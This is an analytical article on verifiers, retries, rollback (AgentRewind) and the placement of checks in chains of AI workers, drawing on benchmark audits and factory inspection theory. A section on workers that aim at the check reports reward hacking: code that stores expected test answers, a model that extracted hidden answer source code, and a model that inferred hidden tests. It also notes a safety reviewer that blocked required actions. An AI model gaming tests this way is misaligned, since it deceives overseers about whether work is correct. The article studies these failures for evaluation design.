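| Right answer per sample | Margin | Sampling alone, at least | Verified retries |
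|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.5 | 7,100 calls | 2,700 units |
| 55% | 0.1 | 178,000 calls | 3,600 units |

A verifier is most useful when the worker is right only slightly more often than it is wrong. If the most common answer is wrong, taking more samples makes a vote more likely to select it, but verified retries still eventually reach the right answer.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the interval formula on GPT-6 Astra. The model worked through chains of 16 steps, each of which multiplied a number of up to 16 digits by a constant, added another constant and kept the last 16 digits. In a calibration run it got 4.9% of steps wrong, from which the researchers predicted that 45% of unchecked chains would come out right. In the test, 51 of 100 did. They then added a program that checked segments perfectly, and counted each check as equivalent to 1, 4 or 16 steps. Among the intervals they compared,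 those that used the fewest steps in total, including checks, were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as the formula had predicted.

These tests support the arithmetic, but under conditions that favor it. The checking program could calculate the right answer by itself, so nobody would need the model for such a task. Even under these conditions, the error rate varied sharply between steps, and a single error rate described the repeated samples poorly.

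### Retries that fail in the same way

The formula assumes that a rejected segment is as likely to succeed on the next attempt as any other segment. But a rejected segment is more likely than average to be a hard one. In the example, a 20-step segment succeeds 82% of the time. Suppose this is an average over two kinds of segment, where nine in ten succeed 90% of the time and one in ten succeeds 10% of the time. The first kind needs 1.1 attempts on average and the second needs ten, so the overall average is two attempts per segment instead of 1.22. The total rises from 1,470 units to 2,400, although the success rate on first attempts is still 82%.

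If the worker cannot complete a segment, it will retry forever. If each step had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being impossible for the worker, impossible steps would block 63% of thousand-step chains, however often the verifier checked them.

Zhao and colleagues show that errors need not be fully independent. If the chance of an error at each step stays between a lower and an upper limit, including after every rollback, the expected cost lies between the formula's values for those two limits. This range is of little help when the upper limit is close to 1. Real agents do seem to face tasks where it is, since Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of the same METR task usually either all succeed or all fail.

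A limit on retries caps the work spent on a segment. Progress on a hard segment usually requires changing something about the next attempt, such as the instructions, the worker or the starting information.

### AgentRewind

In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a rollback system that changes the information the agent has when it tries again. Before each model decision, the system saves the agent's conversation and the files in its working folder. The agent has one tool that lists earlier points in the run and another that returns to one of them. To go back, it must write a note, for example about which assumption proved false or what to try instead. The system restores the conversation and files to the chosen point, adds the note and lets the agent continue.

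It restores the earlier part of the run from the record without rerunning its actions, so it does not repeat a payment made before that point.

The researchers tested the system on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements that a program could check. Whenever an agent submitted its work, the program described the first unmet requirement. A run ended in failure if the same requirement came up five times in a row. The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over three runs:

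| After a rejected submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62% | 34% |
| Restart from the beginning, with a record of past failures | 78% | 43% |
| Continue or rewind, as the agent chooses | 88% | 51% |

The advantage over restarting was statistically significant for GPT-5.4 but not for the smaller model. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate set of 89 tasks, rewinding completed 83%, continuing 79% and restarting 71%. The researchers set no limit on steps or tokens, so these figures don't show which strategy completes the most tasks within a given number of steps or tokens.

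One task shows why returning to an intermediate checkpoint can be better than continuing or starting over. The agent had to repair a library for astronomical images and make a catalogue of image files, leaving six deliberately damaged test files unchanged. All three agents first repaired the library. The agent that could only continue then ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files, and it could not recreate their exact contents. The agent that started over got the files back each time but lost its repairs, and after 26 restarts it still had not met all the requirements at once. The third agent made the same mistake, returned to the point just before it with a note about the cause, and finished the task.

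Zhuang and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, using GPT-5.4:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 88% |
| Restores the files but not the conversation | 66% |
| Restores both but adds no note | 51% |
| Restores the conversation but not the files | 44% |

The last two versions did worse than the 62% of agents that never rewound. Without a note, the agent may well repeat its bad plan. The test probably exaggerates this effect, because the researchers set the model to always choose its most probable output, which makes repetition more likely. In the last version, the agent's conversation described files that no longer existed in that form. This agrees with Pakhomov and colleagues' finding that correcting an agent's history does harm when the error remains in the world.

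In a further experiment, agents using each strategy started from the same 50 failed runs. Agents that could rewind rescued 30% of them, compared with 8% for agents that could only continue. The other 70% still failed, even though the rewinding agents had a reliable checker, a choice of restore points and notes on what had gone wrong. Agents in ordinary work would have less help, since few projects come with a program that checks every requirement and reports the first one missing.

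### Actions that rollback cannot undo

AgentRewind restores only files in the working folder, so it cannot undo network requests, calls to outside services or changes in programs running elsewhere. Even inside the folder, ordinary tools can permanently destroy information. In one of the 82 tasks, the agent has to remove leaked passwords from a code repository's history and also recover colleagues' work that is no longer on any branch. If the agent removes the passwords first, that work is lost unless a copy of the repository exists.

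The cost formula counts only the work of redoing a rejected segment. Suppose that one error in 50 also causes damage that nobody can undo, such as sending customers the wrong refund. The thousand-step chain with checks every 20 steps takes about 1,220 steps, including repeats, and each step has a 0.02% chance of causing such damage. About 22% of chains will do so at least once, even though every chain ends with a correct result. Checking after every step lowers this only to 18%, because each check still comes after the action.

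If an action can't be rolled back, the check has to come before it. For example, a worker can prepare a batch of refunds, and the chain can send it once a verifier has accepted it. Steps that only read or draft can wait for the next regular checkpoint.

Zhuang and colleagues tested a broader version of this, in which a small safety model reviewed every action before the agent could carry it out. In one case it stopped an agent from rewriting a reference file that the agent was supposed to leave unchanged. But GPT-5.4 completed 34% of the tasks with this review and 62% without it, probably because the safety model also blocked actions that the tasks required.

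## Verifiers and test suites that make mistakes

Real verifiers pass some wrong work, and retries don't fix those errors because only rejected work is retried. With a perfect verifier, retries would remove every error, and the only question would be how much extra work they took.

### The errors that remain

Suppose workers make 10,000 attempts at steps with a 5% error rate, and the verifier accepts 10% of wrong work and rejects 5% of correct work.

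| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 9,500 | 500 |
| Accepted | 9,025 | 50 |
| Rejected | 475 | 450 |

The verifier accepts 9,075 pieces of work, of which 50 (0.55%) are wrong. The chain then retries the 925 rejected steps. If the second attempts are like the first, the verifier accepts about 835 correct pieces and 4.6 wrong ones, so 0.55% are wrong again. Later rounds add accepted work in the same proportions, so more retries don't change the error rate of the accepted work.

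Let *e* be the worker's error rate, *a* the false-accept rate and *r* the false-reject rate. One attempt ends in a false accept with probability *ea* and in a correct acceptance with probability (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*). Everything else goes back for another attempt. The share of accepted work that is wrong is therefore

*ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)).

With an error rate of 0.55% per step, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 58% of the time, compared with 0.6% without verification. The success rate still decays exponentially with chain length, falling to 0.4% at 1,000 steps. When all three rates are small, the formula is close to *ea*, so improving the verifier helps about as much as improving the worker. Halving either *a* or *e* raises the 100-step success rate from 58% to 76%.

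False rejects mainly add attempts. The average number of attempts per accepted step is 1/(*ea* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)), which is 1.10 in the example and would be 1.05 without false rejects. If the verifier rejected half of all correct work, each step would take an average of 2.08 attempts. The share of accepted work that is wrong would also rise, to 1.04%, because each rejected correct answer gives the worker another chance to produce a wrong one that passes. The 100-step chain would then succeed 35% of the time.

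### Retrying hard steps

This calculation assumes that all steps are equally hard. Suppose instead that the workers always get 95 steps in 100 right and always get the other five wrong. The average error rate is still 5%, and after one round 0.55% of the accepted work is still wrong. With unlimited retries, however, all 100 pieces eventually pass, including the five wrong ones, so the final error rate is 5%, the same as with no verifier. A perfect verifier would have stopped the chain at each of those five steps, but this one accepts the wrong work after ten attempts on average.

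Limiting retries prevents most of this damage. With a limit of two attempts per step, 1.0% of the accepted work is wrong, and about four steps in 100 go to a different worker or a person. Repeated rejections are also a sign that work accepted later may be wrong. In this example, work that passes on the fourth attempt is wrong 97% of the time.

### The ceiling on resampling

In 2024 some researchers hoped that a cheap model could match an expensive one by retrying until its code passed the tests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examined this idea using HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises that each have an extended version with many more tests. The paper used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests as the ground truth, so a solution that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones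 was a false accept. One exercise was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

A model's accuracy cannot exceed the share of its passing solutions that are correct, however many times it tries. This ceiling was lower for weaker models because more of their passing solutions were wrong. For many of them, it was below what GPT-4o achieved in a single attempt. The formula explains part of the difference between weaker and stronger models. With the verifier from the example, raising the worker's error rate from 5% to 50% raises the share of accepted work that is wrong from 0.55% to 9.5%.

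Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct solution one point and each false accept a penalty of up to eight points, with zero for finding nothing. Even with no deduction for extra attempts, the best limit was often fewer than ten attempts. At a penalty of four points, it was five or fewer for all four models they compared. At that penalty, accepting a solution raises the expected score only if the solution is more than 80% likely to be correct. Solutions accepted on later attempts tend to fall below that threshold because most of the exercises still unsolved are hard. At high enough penalties, the best number of attempts was zero. For the Code Llama and Command models, however, false accepts rose slowly with the number of attempts, so many more attempts were worthwhile at low penalties. The researchers could not say why.

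The exercises were short, people had written the tests, and the study assumed no false rejects. The effect came largely from exercises with poor tests, which suggests better tests would raise the ceiling considerably.

Later studies confirm the ceiling. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had language models check their own answers and those of other models, with up to ten attempts per problem. For each of 144 pairings of solver and verifier, they subtracted the solver's accuracy from the share of accepted answers that were correct. This difference predicted the measured improvement better with ten attempts than with three. Models gained least from checking their own answers.

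Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact success rate for a limited number of attempts. If each attempt passes with probability *s*, the chance of ending with a correct answer after up to *N* attempts is

ceiling × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ).

In the opening example, the ceiling is 99.45% and *s* is 90.75%. The success rate is 90.3% with one attempt, 98.6% with two and 99.4% with three, so nearly all of the benefit comes from the first retry. Iyengar also proves that false accepts lower the success rate by at most *N* times the false-accept rate. With a 1% false-accept rate and a limit of three attempts, the loss is at most three percentage points. This loss applies at every step, so a verifier with good tests can be treated as nearly perfect in a short chain but not in a long one.

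Iyengar found that, on three sets of programming problems, a wrong solution was more likely to pass the tests if it came from a more capable model. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are evidently harder to catch. If a new worker halves *e* but its mistakes are twice as likely to pass, the share of accepted work that is wrong hardly changes.

Running a model verifier several times and taking the majority verdict can also increase errors. If the verifier accepts a particular wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority vote over many calls will almost always accept it. Iyengar found that extra calls lowered the ceiling on a set of competition mathematics problems, but not on a set of graduate-level science questions.

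### Tests that reject correct work

Test suites are common verifiers for AI-written code, and several audits in 2026 measured how often they are wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from bug reports in open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code, and must produce a fix without seeing the tests used to check it. Those tests come from the human programmer's original change.

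OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, each reviewed by at least six engineers. The audit found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4%. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one test imported a function called get_annotation, which the problem description didn't mention, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description didn't ask for. One problem described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three bugs.

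The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The flawed ones make up about 16% of the full set of 500. Epoch AI, a research organisation, put the share of flawed problems at 5 to 10%.

Retrying does not get a worker past a test like the one for get_annotation. The false-reject rate on that problem is close to 100%, regardless of the average over all problems, so a worker with a correct solution will keep failing until it happens to guess the name.

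In February, OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but it withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing that set too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. Most had tests that were too strict, or instructions that left out a requirement or misled the model.

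### Tests that pass wrong work

Some of the broken tasks had the opposite fault, with tests that covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all SWE-bench Pro tasks, while the agents that reviewed the tasks did so in only 4.1%. Such flaws are easy to miss because a wrong solution that passes doesn't attract attention the way a correct one that fails does.

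These are shares of tasks, but the formula uses shares of solutions. VentureBeat reports that the company Datacurve estimated the shares of solutions directly in an audit. Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro and 30 from another benchmark, DeepSWE, and ran ten model configurations three times on each task. A language model then judged whether each solution really worked.

| | False accepts | False rejects | 100-step chain with 5% worker errors |
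|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 8.5% | 24% | 56% |
| DeepSWE | 0.3% | 1.1% | 98% |

The last column applies the residual-error formula to these rates. The formula assumes that mistakes fall at random on equally hard steps, which the examples above contradict, so the column is at best a rough guide to how much the quality of a test suite matters. The judge was also a language model that can make mistakes, and these would matter most for rates as low as DeepSWE's.

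### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

A test suite can also be right about everything it tests and still pass work that a project's maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into it, would reject. In a study by METR (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, mixed with 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know which changes came from AI. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, which suggests that human verifiers are inconsistent too.

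METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24 percentage points below the test scores on average, and maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were not designed to check.

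Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes when tests determined success and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. Both figures are rough because the problems cover a narrow range of lengths. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise after a review. METR expects better instructions to fix many of the quality problems. It tested no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

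METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller study, found an even wider gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of a set of real tasks, but none of the changes METR reviewed by hand, whether passing or failing, was ready to merge. The reasons included missing tests and problems with formatting and general code quality.

METR found fewer false rejects than OpenAI. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected a valid change on only one problem. The results differ partly because METR and OpenAI counted different things, since a change can fail a flawed test and also be wrong. METR's sample was also small and not random, and OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing.

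### When errors are rare, most alarms are false

In the opening example, 475 of the 925 rejected pieces of work were correct, so just over half of the alarms were false. If the worker's error rate falls to 1% and the verifier stays the same, it rejects 495 correct pieces and 90 wrong ones, and 85% of the alarms are false. This rise in the share of false alarms as errors become rarer is called the *base-rate effect*.

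Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, measured the effect in programs that look for invented citations in scientific papers. They gave language models a mixture of real and false references and recorded how many of each the models flagged. In their test set more than half of the references were false, but they take 2% as a realistic rate for papers submitted to a conference. For 1,000 references, of which 20 are false, their results imply:

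| Checker | False references flagged | Real references flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 20 | 158 of 980 | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 of 20 | 688 of 980 | 3% |

Gemini's flags are the most reliable, but it misses half of the false references. Sonnet finds nearly all of them, but someone has to check 176 references to confirm 18. Rewording the instructions changed a model's false-reject rate by 10 to 37 percentage points but hardly changed the ranking of the models.

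Giving a checker more information did not necessarily make its flags more reliable. When GPT-5.1 could search publication databases, it caught 97% of the false references instead of 84%, but it also flagged 48% of the real ones instead of 41%. It tended to flag a reference if any one database had no record of it, and every database lacks some real papers. A two-stage system did much better. A program with fixed rules settled the clear cases, and a language model then checked only the uncertain ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, the system caught 99% of the false references and flagged under 4% of the real ones. If 2% of references were false, about a third of its flags would be right. Kim and colleagues treat the system's performance as an upper bound, because they developed the first-stage program alongside the test set.

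A false alarm is more wasteful when a person has to review it than when it only triggers another attempt. A developer who switches to more accurate workers should expect a larger share of the alarms to be false, and may need a verifier that raises fewer false alarms to keep the reviews worth the reviewers' time.

### Workers that aim at the check

A verifier's false-accept rate depends on the kinds of mistakes it checks. Suppose the three book orders used to test the refund program catch 90% of ordinary programming mistakes. A worker that can see these orders, and keeps editing the program until it passes, could write one that stores the three expected answers and returns them. This program would pass every time, even though it is useless for any other order.

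Such work is rare among honest mistakes but becomes common if the worker tries to pass or its training rewards passing. *a* then rises from 10% towards 100%, even though the verifier hasn't changed. At 100%, the formula gives an error rate of 5.2% in accepted work, slightly worse than with no check, because the verifier catches no errors and still rejects some correct work.

In June 2026, METR documented that GPT-5.6 Sol had extracted hidden source code containing details of a task's expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the runs in which the model cheated. A false-accept rate measured on older models that did not look for such shortcuts would have been little help in interpreting these results.

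Hiding the tests from the worker is a defence only if the worker cannot infer or remember what they contain. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called edit_only, which the description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model identified the parameter as one introduced in a later version of the software and predicted that the hidden tests would check for it. Information about the change was evidently in the model's training data, since the project and its release notes were public.

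## Which steps to check

Spacing checkpoints evenly is a good rule when all steps are alike. Usually, though, some steps go wrong more often than others, some are harder to check, and some errors waste a week of later work while others affect only a footnote. Rolled throughput yield doesn't account for this difference in damage, because a percentage point lost at any station counts the same. A developer who can't check every step needs another way to choose which ones to check, and manufacturers had worked out much of the method by the late 1960s.

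### All or none

The statistician W. Edwards Deming described a rule for the simplest case, a single purchased part, in his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*. Suppose a factory builds the part into a product and tests every product before shipping. Inspecting one part costs $0.50. If a bad part gets through, the product fails its test and the repair costs $20. For 1,000 parts, full inspection costs $500, and no inspection costs $20 for each bad part. The costs are equal at 25 bad parts, so the break-even defect rate is

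0.50 / 20 = 2.5%.

Above that rate the factory should inspect every part, and it should inspect no parts below it. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* calls this the all-or-none rule. The rule assumes that good parts never cause a failure and that the factory has spares to replace the bad ones.

Inspecting only some of the parts is never cheaper than inspecting all or none. With 4% bad parts, full inspection costs $500, no inspection $800, and inspecting half of them $650. Each inspection costs 50 cents and saves 80 cents on average. These figures are the same for every part, so if one part is worth inspecting, all of them are. According to Michel Baudin's blog (2017), Deming considered it a waste of money to accept or reject whole shipments based on a sample.

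This changes if the factory can tell riskier parts from safer ones. Suppose half of the 1,000 parts come from a supplier with 7% bad parts and half from a supplier with 1%. The average is still 4%, but the factory should now inspect only the riskier supplier's parts. Inspecting them costs $250, and the five bad parts from the other supplier cost $100, for a total of $350 instead of $500. Selective checking of AI workers also relies on separating riskier work from safer work.

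### Lines with many stages

Lindsay and Bishop (1964), in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, showed that the cheapest inspection plan for a production line that scraps defective items is to inspect either all or none of the items after each stage. White (1966), in *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans*, found the same, under certain conditions, for a line that replaces defective items.

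The reason is the same as for a single part. If the plan is fixed at every other stage, each extra item inspected at this stage adds the same cost and removes the same expected loss. The total cost therefore changes linearly with the number of items inspected, so inspecting either none or all of them minimizes it. Applying this to each stage in turn gives a plan with no partial inspection.

Even so, a line with 20 stages has about a million possible plans. Trippi's master's thesis, *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning* (1968), uses a shortcut that White, the thesis supervisor, had developed. If inspectors find every defect made since the previous inspection, the cost of a stretch between two inspections depends only on where it starts and ends. A planner can calculate this cost for each of the 231 possible stretches in a 20-stage line, then find the cheapest series of stretches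 from start to finish, much as navigation software finds a route.

A small example shows how much the placement of checks can matter. Four AI workers prepare and run a simulation. The design takes 2 units of work and is wrong 5% of the time, the code takes 4 units and is wrong 10% of the time, and the settings take 1 unit and are wrong 3% of the time. The simulation takes 100 units and goes wrong 1% of the time. Each check takes 1 unit, finds every error since the last check and sends the chain back to the earliest faulty step. Assume repeated steps come out right and the chain always ends with a check.

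| Checks after | Average cost of checks and repeated work |
|---|---|
| Simulation only | 19.7 units |
| Design and simulation | 16.2 |
| Code and simulation (even spacing) | 6.7 |
| Settings and simulation | 3.9 |
| Every step | 5.5 |

The best place for an early check is just before the simulation, because 17% of runs have gone wrong by then and simulating each of them would waste 100 units. A check placed elsewhere still works better after the coding step than before it, because coding is the most error-prone step.

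The usual practical rules are to check before expensive or irreversible steps and after steps that often go wrong. Trippi mentions another situation, in which an inspector can easily test an assembly until someone adds the outer casing, but cannot test it afterwards. A summary can have the same effect in a chain of AI workers. In the refund chain, checking the module before the handoff could have found the comment about tax, but the integrator saw only the summary.

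Trippi's experiments also suggested that placing inspections suboptimally has fairly little effect on total cost. This holds for only part of the table. Checking every step adds just 1.6 units to the total cost of the best plan, but omitting the check before the simulation can add far more.

The all-or-none result fails when costs are not linear. If a customer tolerates one defect but cancels the contract after three, the third defect costs far more than the first. A shortage of inspectors can also force a factory to inspect only part of a batch.

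*Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, by Eppen and Hurst (1974), shows that when inspection is imperfect, the best policy at a stage is usually to inspect on one side of a single defect-rate threshold and not on the other. It also shows that there are exceptions, in which inspection may be worthwhile at one defect rate but not at a higher one.

### Sherlock and the position of a step

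The effect of an error in a chain of language models is harder to predict than the cost of a bad part in a factory, because a later worker may correct the error. Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Sherlock* by causing errors on purpose. They had a model divide tasks into workflows, in which a step can take input from several earlier steps, and ran each workflow normally. They then changed one step's instructions, removed some of its context or replaced its output with a faulty one. After rerunning the steps that followed, they recorded how much the final accuracy changed.

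In more than 15,000 recorded runs, errors in the last step did the most damage, followed by errors in the first. Later steps could often correct an error in the middle, but no later step can correct an error in the last one. A misreading of the task at the start can affect every step that follows. Among the middle steps, those that combined more inputs were more vulnerable. The number of steps that used a step's output hardly mattered.

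Sherlock therefore checks the last step, then the first, then the middle steps in order of how many inputs they have, until its budget runs out. With the same budget, this order gave higher accuracy than random or evenly spaced checks.

The ranking measures how much damage an error at each step does, but not how often each step goes wrong, because Ro and colleagues used the same mix of artificial errors at every step. Deming's rule requires both quantities, since checking a crucial step that almost never fails may waste money.

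Sherlock also chooses a verifier for each step. The options include having the model criticise its own answer, asking a larger model for criticism, taking the majority of several answers, and letting models debate. In the worst case, using one verifier on one output raised the cost to 53 times that of the unverified run. Spending more did not reliably improve accuracy, and some verifiers reduced it. On one set of tool-use tasks, the unverified model scored 66%. The score rose to 71% when a judge picked the existing answer closest to the majority, but fell to 40% when the same judge wrote a new answer based on the majority, probably because the judge often ignored formatting instructions.

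A small trained model predicts which verifier will give the largest gain in accuracy minus a penalty for cost. The developer sets the penalty, and so decides how much a correct answer is worth. Averaged over three benchmarks, Sherlock was 18.3% more accurate than the same workflows without verification, and its verification cost 26% less than that of a system that searches for good workflows by trial and error.

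To save time, Sherlock starts the next steps while the verifier is still working and discards their work if the verifier changes the answer substantially. This shortened the time to a verified result by 22 to 49% on average, depending on the benchmark, but wasted some work. For code and mathematics, Sherlock discards the later work after any revision, because quick measures of text similarity could not detect whether two answers were equivalent. The workers in these tests were copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Stronger workers make fewer errors, so the same checks would have less to correct.

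### Checking a coding agent's next action

*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) tested selective checking within a single agent's run. The agent, based on the model MiniMax-M2.7, worked on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. At each check, the agent proposed several possible next actions and a verifier chose one for the agent to carry out.

| Steps checked | Share of steps | Problems solved | Cost relative to no checks |
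|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| All | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Steps that repair the code | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| Closing steps | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |
| Steps chosen by a trained model | 3.4% | 77.2% | 1.09 |

Checking every step shortened the average run from 46 actions to 36, but the extra proposals and comparisons cost much more than the shorter runs saved. Checking only the last steps did at least as well for about half the total cost, which fits Sherlock's finding about last steps.

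For the bottom row, Zou and colleagues trained a small model with 4 billion parameters to score each proposed action. The agent goes ahead unless the score is low, in which case it proposes alternatives and the small model picks the best. With a different agent, based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same method raised the share of solved problems from 72.6% to 74.3% at 1.13 times the cost.

These gains are small. The improvement for MiniMax-M2.7 is about nine problems out of 500, and results varied by roughly a percentage point between repeated runs. The rows for all steps, every fifth step, repair steps and closing steps each come from a single run, so their ranking could be partly due to chance. The researchers chose the score threshold for MiniMax-M2.7 using 202 of the same 500 problems, though they did not tune it separately for DeepSeek. The costs exclude the small model, even though it reads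 every proposed action.

The evidence against checking every step is stronger. On the 202 problems, one version of the trained model did best when it checked fewer than 1% of steps, solving 72%. It solved 67% when it checked every step, while the agent solved 68% with no checks. Zou and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to compare very different actions, whereas an agent's own alternatives often differ only slightly.

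Telling the agent about the verifier had a larger effect. When the agent knew that a verifier would choose among its proposals, and was told to make them diverse, it solved only 69 to 70% of the 500 problems. Its work changed most early in the run, when it normally moves from exploring the code to fixing it.

### When a better check is worth its price

Anand and Singh give a rule for choosing between two checks in the repair model described earlier, where *m* is the share of inputs already wrong and *g* the chance of a new error. If a wrong output costs *L*, moving from a check that catches a share *r*₁ of the inherited errors to one that catches *r*₂ is worthwhile if

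extra price ≤ *L* × (1 − *g*) × *m* × (*r*₂ − *r*₁).

The right-hand side is the value of the inherited errors that only the better check removes. It includes the factor 1 − *g* because removing an inherited error achieves nothing if the step then makes a new one. If the step makes no new errors and the choice is between a perfect check and no check, the rule becomes Deming's rule, *m* ≥ price/*L*.

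A good check early in a chain makes later checks less valuable because fewer wrong inputs reach them. Suppose a wrong output costs $20, the step makes new errors 2% of the time, and the better check catches 90% of inherited errors instead of 60%. If 10% of inputs are wrong, the better check is worth up to 20 × 0.98 × 0.10 × 0.30 = $0.59 more. If only 2% are wrong, it is worth up to $0.12 more.

The rule applies to one step with a fixed share of wrong inputs. Using the better check at every step also lowers that share. In the same example, the share of wrong states settles at 3.3% with the weaker check and 2.2% with the better one, a difference worth 21 cents per step. If a developer with the better check already installed measured 2.2% wrong inputs and applied the one-step rule, they would value the check at only 13 cents and might remove it by mistake.

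### When the error rate is unknown

The factory models usually assume that error rates are known, but even a factory may not know its own. Chevalier and Wein (1997), in *Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly*, tried to find the best inspection policy for a Hewlett-Packard plant that made about 50 types of circuit board and whose managers vaguely felt they were testing too much. The researchers collected a great deal of data but could not estimate the model's inputs well enough to find the optimum. The plant had measurements only under its existing policy, and changing the policy at one stage would have changed which defects reached the next.

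They used the model piecemeal instead, and their limited results suggested that this rough policy was much better than the plant's old one. This is encouraging for AI chains, where a developer often knows the costs better than the error rates. A developer can see that a check belongs before a week-long simulation or a batch of payments without knowing the exact error rate. The rule about error-prone steps is less dependable, because a new model or a different kind of project can change which steps are error-prone.

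A check's reliability can also change unnoticed, for example when a test program shares a broken tool with the worker it checks. Anand and Singh assume that the chain uses an imperfect warning signal to update the probability that the cheap check has deteriorated. Suppose the losses are as before, 10% of inputs are wrong, and there are no new errors. A test costs 10 cents and catches 80% of errors when it works but 20% when it has deteriorated, while an independent reviewer costs 60 cents and always catches 90%. After subtracting its price, the test is worth $1.50 in good condition and $0.30 in bad, and the reviewer is worth $1.20. The chain should therefore switch to the reviewer once the probability of deterioration exceeds 25%. In Anand and Singh's simulations, switching helped only if the signal was informative and the best check depended on the tool's condition.

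Sampling also becomes useful again when error rates vary. In Deming's example, one in five batches of 1,000 parts might have 10% bad parts while the others have none. The average is 2%, so under the rule the factory inspects nothing, and bad parts cost it an average of $400 per batch. If it instead inspects 20 parts from each batch, and the rest only when it finds a bad one, the average cost falls to about $144. Projects given to AI workers may vary in the same way, since repeated runs of one task tend to succeed or fail together. A few early checks can then show whether a project needs many more. The chain should also check a small random share of the steps it normally leaves unchecked, or its developers may not notice when those steps start to go wrong.

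## Reliable computation from unreliable parts

An imperfect verifier only slows the decay of a chain's success rate, and a second verifier to check the first would make mistakes too. John von Neumann asked whether a machine can be reliable if every part can fail, including the parts that correct errors. He raised the question in lectures he gave in January 1952, which were published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*.

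His parts were *gates*, which take signals of 0 or 1 and output a 0 or 1 by a fixed rule. Each gate gives the wrong output with probability *e*, independently of the others. He began with a simple memory that stores one bit by sending it repeatedly through a single gate. Each pass moves the probability that the bit is wrong closer to 50%, multiplying the remaining gap by 1 − 2*e*. If *e* is 5%, a bit that starts out right is wrong 33% of the time after 10 passes and 49.7% of the time after 50, when it holds almost no information about the original. The error levels off at 50% instead of 100% because a second flip undoes the first.

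### Majority voting with a faulty voter

The remedy is to keep three copies of the bit and feed them to a majority gate, which puts out the value that at least two of its inputs have. If each copy is wrong with probability *x*, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3*x*²(1 − *x*) + *x*³ = 3*x*² − 2*x*³.

The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate fails. Adding the two cases gives the new error rate:

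*x*′ = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)(3*x*² − 2*x*³).

Three such voting circuits can feed another majority gate, and the formula applies again. The table starts with copies that are wrong 30% of the time.

| Layers of voting | Gates fail 5% of the time | Gates fail 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 24.4% | 33.0% |
| 2 | 18.5% | 35.3% |
| 3 | 13.1% | 37.1% |
| 5 | 7.2% | 40.0% |
| 10 | 5.9% | 44.3% |

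With the better gates, voting removes most of the error. With the worse ones, every vote adds more error than it removes.

The error rate stops changing when *x*′ equals *x*. This always happens at one half, and it also happens at

*x* = ½(1 ± √((1 − 6*e*)/(1 − 2*e*))).

For a gate error of 5%, these two values are 5.9% and 94.1%. A starting error below 50% moves towards 5.9%, while one above 50% moves towards 94.1% because most of the copies are then wrong and voting favours the majority. Once *e* reaches 1/6, the expression under the root is no longer positive, so 50% is the only value left and every starting error moves towards it.

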